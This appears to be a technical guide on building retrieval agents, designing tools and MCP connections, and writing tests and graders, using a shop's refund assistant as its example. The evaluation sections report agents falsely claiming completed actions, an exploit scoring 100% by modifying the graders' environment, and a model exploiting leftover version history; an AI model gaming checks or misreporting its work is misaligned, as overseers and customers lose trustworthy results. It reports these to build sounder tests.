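Much of the apparent disagreement between Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues comes from what each study compared. Li and colleagues mainly compared file exploration with embedding search. At about the same collection size, Wang and colleagues' file-exploring agent also beat embedding search, by 50.9 to 36.0. The method that overtook file exploration in their study was BM25, which had looked weak in the BrowseComp-Plus tests. Hsu and colleagues showed that this weakness came from how the BM25 agent was set up. With GPT-5, the benchmark's original BM25 agent answered 58.3% of the questions, while theirs, with tuned settings, longer result lists and separate tools for searching and reading, answered 74.6%, slightly more than the original embedding agent's 73.0%.

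Document length also matters. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 consistently beat embedding search, the reverse of the original BrowseComp-Plus result. *SAGE* points out that the BrowseComp-Plus embeddings covered only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, while BM25 indexed all of it. Truncating documents this way helps embedding search if answers tend to come early, because the rest of a long document adds mostly noise. The agents in *SAGE* also wrote keyword queries, which suit BM25, whereas the BrowseComp-Plus agents wrote natural sentences.

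An agent's tools and model limit how well it can explore files. When Li and colleagues gave the small model GPT-5.4 nano only `grep` and a file reader, it answered 61% of 100 questions, compared with 73% when it had a full shell. Wang and colleagues gave their agent more limited tools than either of these setups. Even with the same model and files, the agent's score on the smallest collection fell from 86.3 in their harness to 43.9 in Codex.

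For most collections, the best-supported choice is to give the agent a ranked search, using BM25 alone or with embeddings, and a way to read and search inside the documents it finds. If the collection has only a few thousand documents, file exploration may be accurate enough to justify its cost. Programming agents often explore files. In jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)*, the engineer Colin Flaherty explains that `grep` and `find`, which locates files by name, were enough for a well-known coding test with fairly small repositories. Flaherty considers embeddings essential for large codebases and loosely written text such as chat messages. A refund policy of 40 short passages may need no search, because the whole text fits into every request.

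### Splitting documents and keeping the index fresh

Most indexes store pieces of documents. A small piece matches a narrow query well but can separate a rule from its exceptions. A larger piece keeps them together but uses more tokens, and its embedding combines several subjects, which makes it less distinct. Wang and colleagues used pieces of 1,200 tokens that overlapped by 100. On the smallest collection, BM25's top five pieces included at least one relevant piece for 94.7% of the answerable questions, but all the relevant pieces for only 56.4%. The refund policy divides naturally by rule, with each rule's conditions and exceptions in the same piece. Each piece should keep its document's title and date so that anyone can check an answer against its source.

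An alternative is to index whole documents and let the agent read parts of them. Hsu and colleagues' search tool stored up to 1,000 ranked documents, showed the model excerpts from the top five, and let it browse further or open a document at a given line. Lengthening the list from 5 to 1,000 documents raised the share of relevant documents on it from 70.5% to 95.8%. But the share whose excerpts the model saw never rose above 74.7%, so a longer list helps only if the agent looks further down it.

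An index can also go out of date. `grep` always reads the current files, which is one of the main reasons to use it for code that changes by the hour. A keyword index must be updated whenever a document changes, but the update takes little computation. Embedding search requires new vectors for the changed pieces, and switching to another embedding model requires new vectors for the whole collection. Embedding Wang and colleagues' full collection took 659 million tokens. If a language model built the index, it must read the changed text again.

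When a document changes, the indexing software should remove the old version in the same step that adds the new one. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and the old passage stays in the index, a search will probably return both passages, and the model may use the wrong one. A nightly comparison of the index with the source documents can catch anything the software missed.

### Enforcing each user's access rights

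The program that builds an index can usually read every document in it. Unless the search software checks who is asking, any user of the agent can reach all of those documents, including the shop's internal rules for spotting fraud. Each indexed passage therefore needs the access list of its source document, and the search should remove passages the user isn't allowed to read, then rank the rest. If the software ranks first and filters afterwards, the top five results may all be passages the user can't read, and the filter will leave none.

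The permission filter should take the user's identity from the login, because a mistaken or manipulated model can supply someone else's if identity is an argument to the search tool. Instructing the model to keep restricted passages secret can't replace the filter, because the text is already in the model's context by then. The filter also doesn't protect against a document that an outsider has planted in the collection to influence the model.

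A document's permissions can change even when its text doesn't. When an employee moves to another team, either the index needs the new access list immediately or the search software must check permissions with the source system before it releases each passage. Some graph indexes also store model-written summaries of many documents. A summary can reveal the contents of a restricted document to people who aren't allowed to open it, so only people with permission to read all the sources should be able to search the summary.

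An agent that explores files needs equivalent limits on which files it can open. Wang and colleagues gave their agent three read-only tools and rejected any path outside the document folder. A full shell raised accuracy in Li and colleagues' test, but it can also open any file that its account can read. It should therefore run in an isolated environment that contains only documents the user may see.

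### When to stop searching

An agent misses evidence if it stops searching too early, but searching too long wastes money and may still lead to a wrong answer. Hsu and colleagues gave their agent 300 seconds per question. After 210 seconds, the harness blocked the search tools and told the model to answer from what it had found. In a test with 100 questions, the agent reached 82% accuracy at a total cost of $21.70. Allowing an hour per question raised accuracy by only one percentage point and increased the total cost to $26.30.

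An agent with a time limit can still search in the wrong direction. Hsu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5, which answered 83.1% of the full set of questions, with Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 69.8%. When a guess failed, GPT-5.5 tended to return to the clues in the question, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same guess. A harness can count searches that return nothing new and, after two or three, show the model the original question again.

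Wang and colleagues included 20 questions that had no answer in the collection. Systems that searched once usually declined to answer these, but agents that kept exploring sometimes gave an unsupported answer. For the refund assistant, three searches are probably enough. If none finds a rule covering the claim, the agent should hand the case to a person, along with the queries it tried.

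## Designing tools and managing what the model reads

A model's only information about a tool comes from the tool's definition and the results it returns. If the description is bad, the agent wastes a few searches or, when the tool issues refunds, can pay the wrong sum. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends describing a tool as if to a new colleague, including the terms and formats that the developer takes for granted.

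### Scope, names and results

Anthropic considers it a common mistake to turn every function of an existing program into a separate tool. A program can easily go through an address book entry by entry, but an agent that receives the whole book has to read all of it, so it needs a tool that searches contacts instead of one that lists them. One tool can also replace several, as in Anthropic's example of `get_customer_context`, which replaces separate lookups of a customer's record, transactions and notes.

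Making fewer calls also leaves fewer chances for error. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts open-source agent projects, puts the failure rate above 50% for six or more calls in a row. That figure is too pessimistic for searching, since file-exploring agents can make dozens of calls per question and still answer most questions correctly. It is more believable for chains in which each call needs an exact value from the previous one. But combining an order lookup and a refund into one tool would be a bad idea, because the harness could no longer allow the lookup while holding the refund for approval.

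Names matter most when tools overlap. If the shop adds a courier's tools, `courier_search` and `policy_search` are harder to confuse than two tools called `search`. Anthropic found that whether the service's name came at the start or the end of a tool's name affected test scores, and that the effect varied by model.

A tool's result should contain what the model needs for its next step and little else. Replacing long random identifiers with names or simple numbers made Claude noticeably more accurate at retrieval. A tool can let the model choose how much detail it gets. In Anthropic's example from the chat program Slack, a detailed reply took 206 tokens and a concise one took 72, but the concise reply left out identifiers that later calls might need. Claude Code limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default. A tool that shortens a result should tell the model that it did so and suggest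 a narrower search. Otherwise, the model may mistake part of a list for the whole list.

### A poor and a good refund tool

This definition is valid, and a model could use it:

```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Processes refunds.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
      "reason": {"type": "string"}
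    }
  }
}
```

Each gap in it invites a particular mistake:

| Gap | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| `id` could mean several things | The model supplies a customer or payment number |
| `amount` has no unit | The model sends 3800, meaning cents, and the shop pays $3,800 |
| `reason` accepts any text | The shop can't count damaged kettles, or apply a rule to them |
| No argument is compulsory | The model omits the amount, and the software refunds the whole order |
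| The description sets no conditions | The model refunds before looking up the order, or when the customer wanted a replacement |

A better version closes these gaps:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order_item",
  "description": "Refund a damaged, missing or wrong item to the card that paid for it. Call get_order first and copy line_number from its result. The shop's software works out the amount. For replacements or part refunds, hand the case to a person.",
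  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number, such as 4417"},
      "line_number": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
      "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "missing", "wrong_item"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "line_number", "quantity", "reason"],
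    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The biggest improvement is removing the amount, which the model has no reason to supply because the shop's database already holds the price. Composio's *How to build great tools for AI agents*, which draws on advice from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, likewise recommends few arguments, fixed lists of options and short examples in the description. The model can still name the wrong order, so the software has to check that the order belongs to this customer.

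Only testing will show which wording works in a tool's description. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search, the model kept adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description. Anthropic also had Claude read transcripts of agents' test runs and then rewrite the company's internal Slack and Asana tools. Claude's versions did better than the researchers' versions on tasks that Claude had not used for the rewriting.

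### Errors that help the model recover

An error message goes into the model's next input, so it should contain what the model needs to recover. The model can't tell from "Error 422" what to fix. A useful message would be: "No refund made. Order 4417 has one line, but the call named line 2. Call get_order to see the lines." For any tool that changes something, the most important part is whether the change took place.

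A tool that doesn't check its arguments can fail without reporting an error. PAIML's *Input Validation and Output Schemas*, part of a programming course, describes a sales tool that expects a start and end date but receives "last month". Without a check, the tool might crash, or it might ignore the dates and return every order, which is worse because the model gets a result that looks normal. With a check, the tool can return an error that quotes the value it received and shows the expected format.

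The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates errors by whether the model can act on them. According to MCP's *Errors*, a tool error is an ordinary result with an error flag, which the model reads, while the software handles protocol errors, such as malformed requests. An MCP proposal, since adopted, classified invalid arguments as tool errors so that the model could correct them without human help.

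Adobe's developer documentation advises correcting invalid input before calling a tool again, and retrying when an outside service fails, with a longer delay before each attempt. The harness can handle retries after service failures without running the model again.

### Making sure a retry can't refund twice

Suppose the payment service refunds $38 but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the harness records a timeout. If the harness or the model retries the refund, the customer may receive $76.

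An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up an order is idempotent. To make a refund idempotent, the harness sends a key with each request, and the payment service stores the key along with the outcome. When a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first confirmation number and moves no money. The service has to reserve the key before it pays, or two requests arriving together could both issue a refund.

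The harness should build the key from the support case, order and line, as in `case902-4417-1`. The key then stays the same whether the harness retries the call or the model reads the timeout message and calls the tool again, while a later claim for another item gets a new key. Generating a new key for every tool call would cover only the harness's own retries, and a model asked to write the key might write a different one the second time. As a second safeguard, the payment software can refuse any refund that would take the total refunded above what the customer paid. The e-mail tool needs a key too, though a duplicate e-mail does less harm.

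### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

The shop could build all its tools into its own harness. MCP becomes useful when the shop wants to use a tool that another company runs, such as its payment provider's refund service, or to share one set of tools among several agents.

MCP has three parts. The host is the application that runs the agent, here the shop's harness. The server is the program that offers the tools. The host creates a client for each server to handle the messages between them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host keeps the full conversation and a server receives only what it needs. The payment server would get the order number and the reason for the refund, but not the customer's complaint.

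Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, and how long the client may reuse the list.
2. The host puts these definitions into the model's input, as it would with its own tools.
3. The model outputs a tool call. The host checks it, and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.
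4. The server checks the arguments, runs the tool and returns text, images or structured data. If it needs something first, such as the user's confirmation, it returns a question instead, and the client sends the call again with the answer.
5. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again.

The repeated call in step 4 must carry a new request number, so a server can't use that number to recognize a duplicate refund and needs a key like the one above.

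A remote server usually needs to know which user a call is for, although authorization is optional in MCP. In the process described by Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server rejects the client's first request and points it to an authorization server. The client opens that server's page in a browser, where the user logs in and approves specific permissions. The client then receives an access token, a string that stands for those permissions, and attaches it to every request. The MCP server must reject any token issued for a different server. If a tool needs a permission that the token lacks, the server names the missing permission and the client can ask the user for it. These steps do not establish that a particular action, such as a refund, is justified.

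### Who governs MCP, and what changed in 2026

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up the foundation as a fund within the Linux Foundation. The fund's board controls budgets and membership, while MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions.

The current Model Context Protocol specification is dated 2026-07-28. In the previous version, a client had to open a session, and its later requests had to reach the same copy of the server unless all the copies shared a record of sessions. The release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy can answer. The refund service must therefore keep its record of used keys in a database that every copy can reach.

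A server that has to store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier that the model passes back as an argument. The specification recommends identifiers with no readable structure, because a model or user might guess at a readable one, but in Anthropic's tests models copied simple numbers more reliably. A server that checks the caller's permission on every call can safely use short identifiers, but one without logins needs long random ones.

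The final version of the protocol also tightened the checks on authorization servers and began to phase out three little-needed features, with at least twelve months' notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers whose servers relied on sessions have to rewrite the code that used them. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) set the next version for 30 March 2027 and promised two versions a year from then on.

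MCP's authorization is designed for a person who is present to approve access in a browser, which is a problem for agents that work unattended. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists five priorities, including a standard way for servers to recognize agents acting for an absent user. MCP use keeps growing, with monthly downloads of its software kits rising from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Automated systems download the same kit many times, so these figures are a better measure of growth than of the number of users.

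### Too many tool definitions

MCP makes it easy to connect an agent to more tools than it needs. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with five servers and 58 tools, whose definitions took about 55,000 tokens, 26,000 of them for GitHub alone. mcp.directory's *MCP context bloat* cites one developer's measurement of 67,300 tokens for seven servers, a third of a 200,000-token context window.

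Tool definitions totaling 55,000 tokens take up 5.5% of a million-token window, but the harness sends them with every run of the model, so a refund that takes five runs would include 275,000 tokens of definitions. Providers charge less for input that begins exactly as the previous request did, because they can reuse the earlier computation. This discount doesn't improve accuracy, which falls when the model has to choose among many similar tools.

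One remedy is to load tool definitions on demand. According to Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, a developer using Claude can mark most tools as deferred and give the model a tool that searches them by text pattern or with BM25. Only the definitions it finds enter the context. In Anthropic's tests with Claude Opus 4, according to adilghazali, this reduced the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700 and raised accuracy on a set of MCP tasks from 49% to 74%. Opus 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may handle a long list of tools better and so gain less.

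Searching for tools can fail in the same way as searching for documents. If the refund tool's description never uses the word "refund", a keyword search for that word won't find it. It makes sense to load from the start the few tools that nearly every task needs. Changing the list of tools partway through a task can also raise the price, because the input no longer begins the same way. *Context Engineering*, an online guide, reports that the developers of the agent Manus keep the list fixed for this reason and block the tools that don't suit the current step. The shop has only four short tool definitions, so it needs neither method.

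### Calling tools from code

With ordinary tool calls, every result passes through the model. To copy a long document from one service to another, the model reads the whole text in one tool's result and then writes it out again as an argument to the other tool. If the model writes a short program that calls both tools, the text can go straight from one to the other, and the model reads only what the program prints.

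In *Code execution with MCP*, Anthropic also uses this method to avoid loading tool definitions. Each tool appears as a file in a folder, and the agent opens only the files it needs. In Anthropic's example, this cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The reduction depends mostly on how many unused tools the agent started with. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, shows how an agent could reach 150,000 tokens by connecting to 50 servers with 20 tools each, at 150 tokens per tool. The 58 tools in Anthropic's other example averaged about 950 tokens each, so a thousand tools of that size would take nearly a million. The percentage reduction in Anthropic's example is therefore a poor guide to what an agent with ten tools would save.

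Savings on whole tasks are smaller. Claude Code Best Practice's *Claude Advanced Tool Use Patterns* (2026) reports that calling tools from code uses about 37% fewer tokens, and that using code to filter web results before the model reads them reduces input tokens by about 24%. AIMultiple tested code execution with only one model, GPT-4.1, and cautions that success depends on how well the model writes code, especially in complicated tasks.

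This approach suits work such as finding the late deliveries among 400 orders, where a program can read all the records and print only the dozen late ones. It is a poor fit for refunds, because a faulty loop could issue hundreds before the model reads any results. Payments should therefore stay outside the program, or each one should still pass through the harness's checks. The program also needs an isolated place to run.

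### Long histories

Even with few tools, a long task fills the context with its own history. Suppose the first input has b tokens and each round adds r more. Over n rounds, the model reads a total of

n · b + r · n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With b = 5,000, r = 2,000 and n = 50, the last input has 103,000 tokens, and the total is 2.7 million. Accuracy suffers as well. Anthropic attributes this partly to the way models relate every token to every other, so that ten times as many tokens make a hundred times as many pairs, and partly to training on mostly shorter texts. The decline is gradual, and some models suffer less than others.

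The simplest remedy, and one of the safest according to Anthropic, is to delete old tool results. If the harness in this example kept only the ten newest rounds, no input would exceed 25,000 tokens and the total would fall to 1.14 million. But deleting text changes the beginning of the input, so the provider can reuse less of its earlier computation. Deleting many results at once disrupts this reuse less often than deleting one per round. Manus's developers deliberately keep failed calls in the context, presumably so that the model doesn't repeat them. A successful search that the agent has already used is safer to delete.

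Compaction goes further by having the model summarize the conversation when the context window is nearly full. The agent then continues from the summary. Claude Code keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs in its summary and adds the five files it opened most recently. A summary may omit something that matters only later. If a summary of the kettle case left out the confirmation number, for example, the agent could issue the refund again, which is another reason for the payment service to keep its own record. Anthropic advises developers to test the summarizing prompt on long, complex transcripts, first making sure that the summaries keep everything relevant and then cutting what they don't need.

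An agent can also save notes in files outside the context and read them back later. While playing Pokémon, Claude kept maps, running counts and battle strategies this way, and continued for hours after its context had been emptied. This demonstration included no comparison to show how much the notes helped. Sen and colleagues put search results in files and found that agents differed in how well they used the files.

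Notes that last from one task to the next need more care, because a mistaken or planted one can affect every later customer. Their content matters more than their length. Tessl's *Context Engineering* cites ETH Zurich research on the instruction files that programming agents read at the start of a task. Short, hand-edited files helped when they held only what the agent couldn't find on its own, such as commands and constraints. Automatically generated files looked helpful but weren't. For the refund assistant, facts such as past refunds belong in the shop's database, where the assistant can use a tool to look up the current value.

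The last method gives part of the job to a subagent, which may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps the main agent's context short, but the main agent can't tell what the summary left out. The method therefore suits broad research better than a decision that depends on one clause of a policy, where the agent making the decision should read the clause itself.

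## Writing tests and graders for an agent

A developer who rewords the refund tool's description or switches to a newer model needs to know whether the assistant has got better or worse. Trying a few conversations by hand works at first, but a fix for one problem can cause another that nobody checks for. Yet three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) sets out a procedure for building one. It defines a task as a single test with a set starting point and conditions for success, and a trial as one attempt at a task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, and a grader is the code, model or person that scores it.

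### Collecting the first tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is too few to detect a small improvement, but early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Most of the tasks come from bug reports, complaints and the checks developers already do by hand. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Anthropic's Marius Buleandra, also suggests searching old transcripts, because customers report only the failures they notice. A cheap model can sort thousands of transcripts and pick out unusual ones for a person to read.

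Two experts who judge the same attempt separately should reach the same verdict. Published benchmarks often don't meet this standard. *SABER* (2025) found tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, in which the customer wants to "pay with the credit card" but has several cards on file. Each task also needs a reference solution, a set of actions that passes every grader, to prove that the task is possible. When a strong agent fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually flawed.

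Some test tasks should require the agent not to act. If every test customer deserves a refund, the developer will gradually tune the assistant to refund everyone. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude's web search, so it tested both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. For the shop, these tasks should include expired claims, orders that belong to someone else and items it has already refunded.

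Every trial should start from the same copy of the database and documents. Otherwise, a refund issued in the first trial could make the second one fail. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. The graders also need to be protected from the agent. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three programming benchmarks, because the agent could modify the environment in which the graders ran.

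The developer should then read transcripts, including those of trials that passed. Buleandra once measured a nine-point gain for a new model on a data analysis test. The transcripts showed that the model had started limiting how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

### Code, model and human graders

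| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses | Use for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Fast, cheap, gives the same verdict every time | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form | Was there exactly one refund, for $38? |
| Model | Handles free text and many acceptable answers | Costs more, varies between runs, has biases | Does the e-mail promise anything the policy doesn't? |
| Person | Best judgement, especially from an expert | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree | Did the model grader judge these 50 e-mails correctly? |

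Anthropic advises grading with code where possible and with a model where code won't do, and using people mainly to check the model's verdicts. If a task has several graders, the developer can require a trial to pass all of them or can give partial credit. Partial credit distinguishes an assistant that found the right rule but failed to issue the refund from one that did nothing useful. For payments, this is useful for diagnosis, but a trial that refunds the wrong order should fail outright.

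### Why the database outranks the agent's report

The assistant's message that $38 is on its way doesn't prove any money has moved. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed trials from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent falsely told the customer it had completed something in 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures. The figure was 3% in telecom failures, where the simulated customer could check the result.

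Asking another model to read the conversation didn't solve the problem. Advani tried five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges, with several prompts. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to mark the agent's task as finished.

A grader should therefore query the database after the trial. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity and record that it did so. They took a correct run and removed only the call that made the record. One grader still accepted the run because the conversation included the customer's date of birth. Another, which treated the database as decisive, rejected it. Sierra, the company behind the τ-bench series, likewise scores the banking tasks in its *𝜏³-Bench* by whether the agent made the right changes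 to the database.

However, a database check alone can't grade a task in which the agent should change nothing. Zhang and colleagues found 24 such tasks among the 146 in τ²-bench. An agent that did nothing passed the database comparison on all 24, and on 23 it received full marks because there was no other check. For example, if the agent should withhold a refund until the customer sends a photograph, a second grader has to confirm that the agent asked for the photograph.

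### When the path matters

Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. But its sample test for a refund requires three calls: an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. The advice and the example are compatible if the grader requires only the steps that the shop's rules require. Checking only the refund in the database would not reveal whether the assistant checked the policy before paying a valid claim, and an assistant that skips that check would also pay invalid claims.

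*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how well graders catch skipped steps, using 100 correct runs from a simulated support desk and 300 copies that each contained one deliberate fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the correct one. A model that was given only the customer's request and the reply flagged many of these 200, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given the whole transcript and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs.

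That judge was much worse at checking the reply. It caught only nine of the 50 runs in which the agent made up a promise to the customer. Mohammadi's code-based grader didn't read replies, so it caught none of them. A stricter rule requiring the standard order of tool calls caught every run where the agent hadn't read the policy. But it also rejected 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the other rules had accepted, which supports Anthropic's warning. The artificial faults and short runs probably explain why the step-by-step judge did so much better than Advani's judges did on real failures.

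Agents often reach the right result improperly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined successful trials by three models on τ-bench and found violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and type of task. They checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data as the tools had returned it. They also counted ignored customer wishes and unanswered questions. GPT-5 made most of these judgements, so the percentages include its mistakes.

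### A complete test for the refund assistant

This test covers the cracked kettle:

```yaml
task: cracked_kettle
start:
  date: 2026-12-01
  database: snapshot_12   # order 4417, line 1: one kettle, $38, delivered 2026-11-22
  policies: version_8
customer:
  logged_in_as: owner of order 4417
  message: "The kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked. I'd like a refund."
reference_solution:
  - get_order: {order_id: "4417"}
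  - search_policies: {query: "item damaged on arrival"}
  - refund_order_item: {order_id: "4417", line_number: 1, quantity: 1, reason: damaged}
  - send_email: {to: address in the order record, text: "We have refunded $38."}
graders:                  # a trial passes only if all three pass
  - type: code, final state
    new_refunds: exactly one, $38.00, for order 4417, line 1
    new_emails: exactly one, to the address in the order record
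    other_records: unchanged
  - type: code, path
    before_refund: [order 4417 looked up, damaged-goods rule retrieved]
  - type: model
    reads: [e-mail, final reply, all tool results]
    questions:
      - Do the e-mail and the reply both give the refund as $38?
      - Do the tool results support every promise made to the customer?
    answers: [yes, no, unknown]
```

The fixed date keeps the kettle within the 30-day limit whenever the test runs. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version from Princeton University, keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, and the faults it lists include past dates that made the requested action impossible. If the assistant asks the customer something, a second model can play the customer, as in the τ-bench series. The path grader requires two lookups, in either order, and allows any others. The judge can answer "Unknown" instead of guessing, and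 a person can review those trials.

Before relying on the graders, the developer should run them on attempts whose correct verdict is known. Zhang and colleagues use four kinds. The reference solution and a harmless variation, such as looking up the order twice, must pass. An attempt that does nothing and a near miss, such as a refund without the e-mail, must fail. The graders for only 89 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks judged all four kinds correctly. The graders for another 33 tasks accepted at least one near miss, and on average they rejected only 53% of the near misses.

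A matching test should check that the assistant withholds a refund when it should. A customer reports a broken $140 coffee machine without sending a photograph, and the assistant passes if it issues no refund and asks for the photograph. Together, the two tests catch an assistant that always issues refunds and one that never does.

### Grading answers built on search

Some customers only want an answer, so there is no database change to check. Anthropic recommends checking three things: whether the retrieved sources support each claim, whether the answer covers the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. The last check matters because last year's policy can support an answer that is now wrong. Code can verify that each cited passage exists, comes from the current policy and appeared in the agent's search results.

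Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, scored citations sentence by sentence. A citation gets 1 point if it supports the whole sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none. Weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. Suppose the assistant writes three sentences about the coffee machine:

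- It promises a full refund and free return postage, but the cited rule covers only the refund (0.5 points).
- It asks for a photograph and cites the rule that requires one (1 point).
- It predicts that the refund will take five days, without a citation (0 points).

Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. Irrelevant citations lower precision, and sentences without citations lower recall.

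An answer can support every claim it makes and still omit a necessary fact, such as the photograph rule. To check coverage, the developer lists the facts a good answer must contain and counts how many appear. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) sensibly assigns people to decide which facts matter and a model to look for them in the answer. If the list has the refund, the photograph rule and the postage, an answer that omits only the postage covers two thirds of it.

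Finally, some test questions should have no answer in the documents, like the 20 that Wang and colleagues included. The scoring has to make declining worthwhile. *Insights*, a page of updates from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), reports OpenAI's argument that models keep inventing facts because tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, guessing can never lower the score. If a wrong answer loses c points, an agent that is right with probability p gains by answering only when

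p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the agent should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Refusing an answerable question must also lower the agent's score, and here the agent forgoes the point that a right answer would have earned.

### Calibrating a model judge

Before trusting a model's grades, the developer should compare them with grades from people who know the subject. Simple agreement can mislead. If experts pass 90 of 100 replies, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

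κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes a reply. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. For the judge that passes everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) is a good example of such a comparison. Three attorneys and three AI models, the candidate judges, scored 341 items from answers to legal questions. Individual attorneys agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 83.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.644, while the models had kappas of 0.708 to 0.726. A judge that errs mostly in one direction would shift every score. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 as its judge partly because that model's errors were fairly balanced, with 5.6% false passes and 7.0% false failures.

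Those results don't guarantee that the same judge will work on other tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on six benchmarks. The judge that did best on five of them came ninth on the sixth, 4.5 percentage points behind the top judge. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, model and human scores for correctness of the result correlated at 0.76 on answers written by people but 0.62 on answers written by models. The comparison set should therefore include the agent's own replies.

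Judges also have known biases, including a preference for answers in a particular position and a preference for their own writing (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). Scoring each reply separately avoids the position bias, and using a judge from another model family may reduce the preference for its own writing. Judges may also be too lenient. In Thakur and colleagues' test, people found no support for 35% of the sentences they checked, while GPT-4o found none for 18%. However, another person who re-examined a sample agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human graders, so the human labels contained mistakes too.

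People should also choose their labels without seeing the judge's. Thakur and colleagues found that human and model labels matched 56% of the time when people worked from scratch, and 72% when they saw the model's label first. The two conditions covered different topics, but some of the increase probably came from people deferring to the model.

A model judge can be inconsistent even with its randomness turned down. MCP-Atlas is a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. When Zhang and colleagues gave its model judge the same input twice, the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. The judge was told to accept numbers up to 5% off, but it failed numbers 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers 6% off on 40. Code could have compared the numbers without these errors.

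When the judge and the experts disagree, the cause may be a vague question, so the developer should read those cases before changing the judge. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, such as accuracy or tone. Arize recommends that the judge quote evidence for each verdict, and that developers compare the judge with the experts again whenever the judge model or the mix of tasks changes. Otherwise, a new judge can make an unchanged agent appear to improve.

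### When the test is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failed trials from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the failures were wrong verdicts. The grader had rejected a correct result in 10.7% of the failures, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

A faulty test can greatly understate an agent's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from scientific papers. Kapoor (2025) explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that replacing the benchmark's standard harness with Claude Code raised the same model's score to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the harness. Claude Code didn't raise every model's score. On the *CORE-Bench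 Hard* leaderboard, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the standard harness and 42% with Claude Code.

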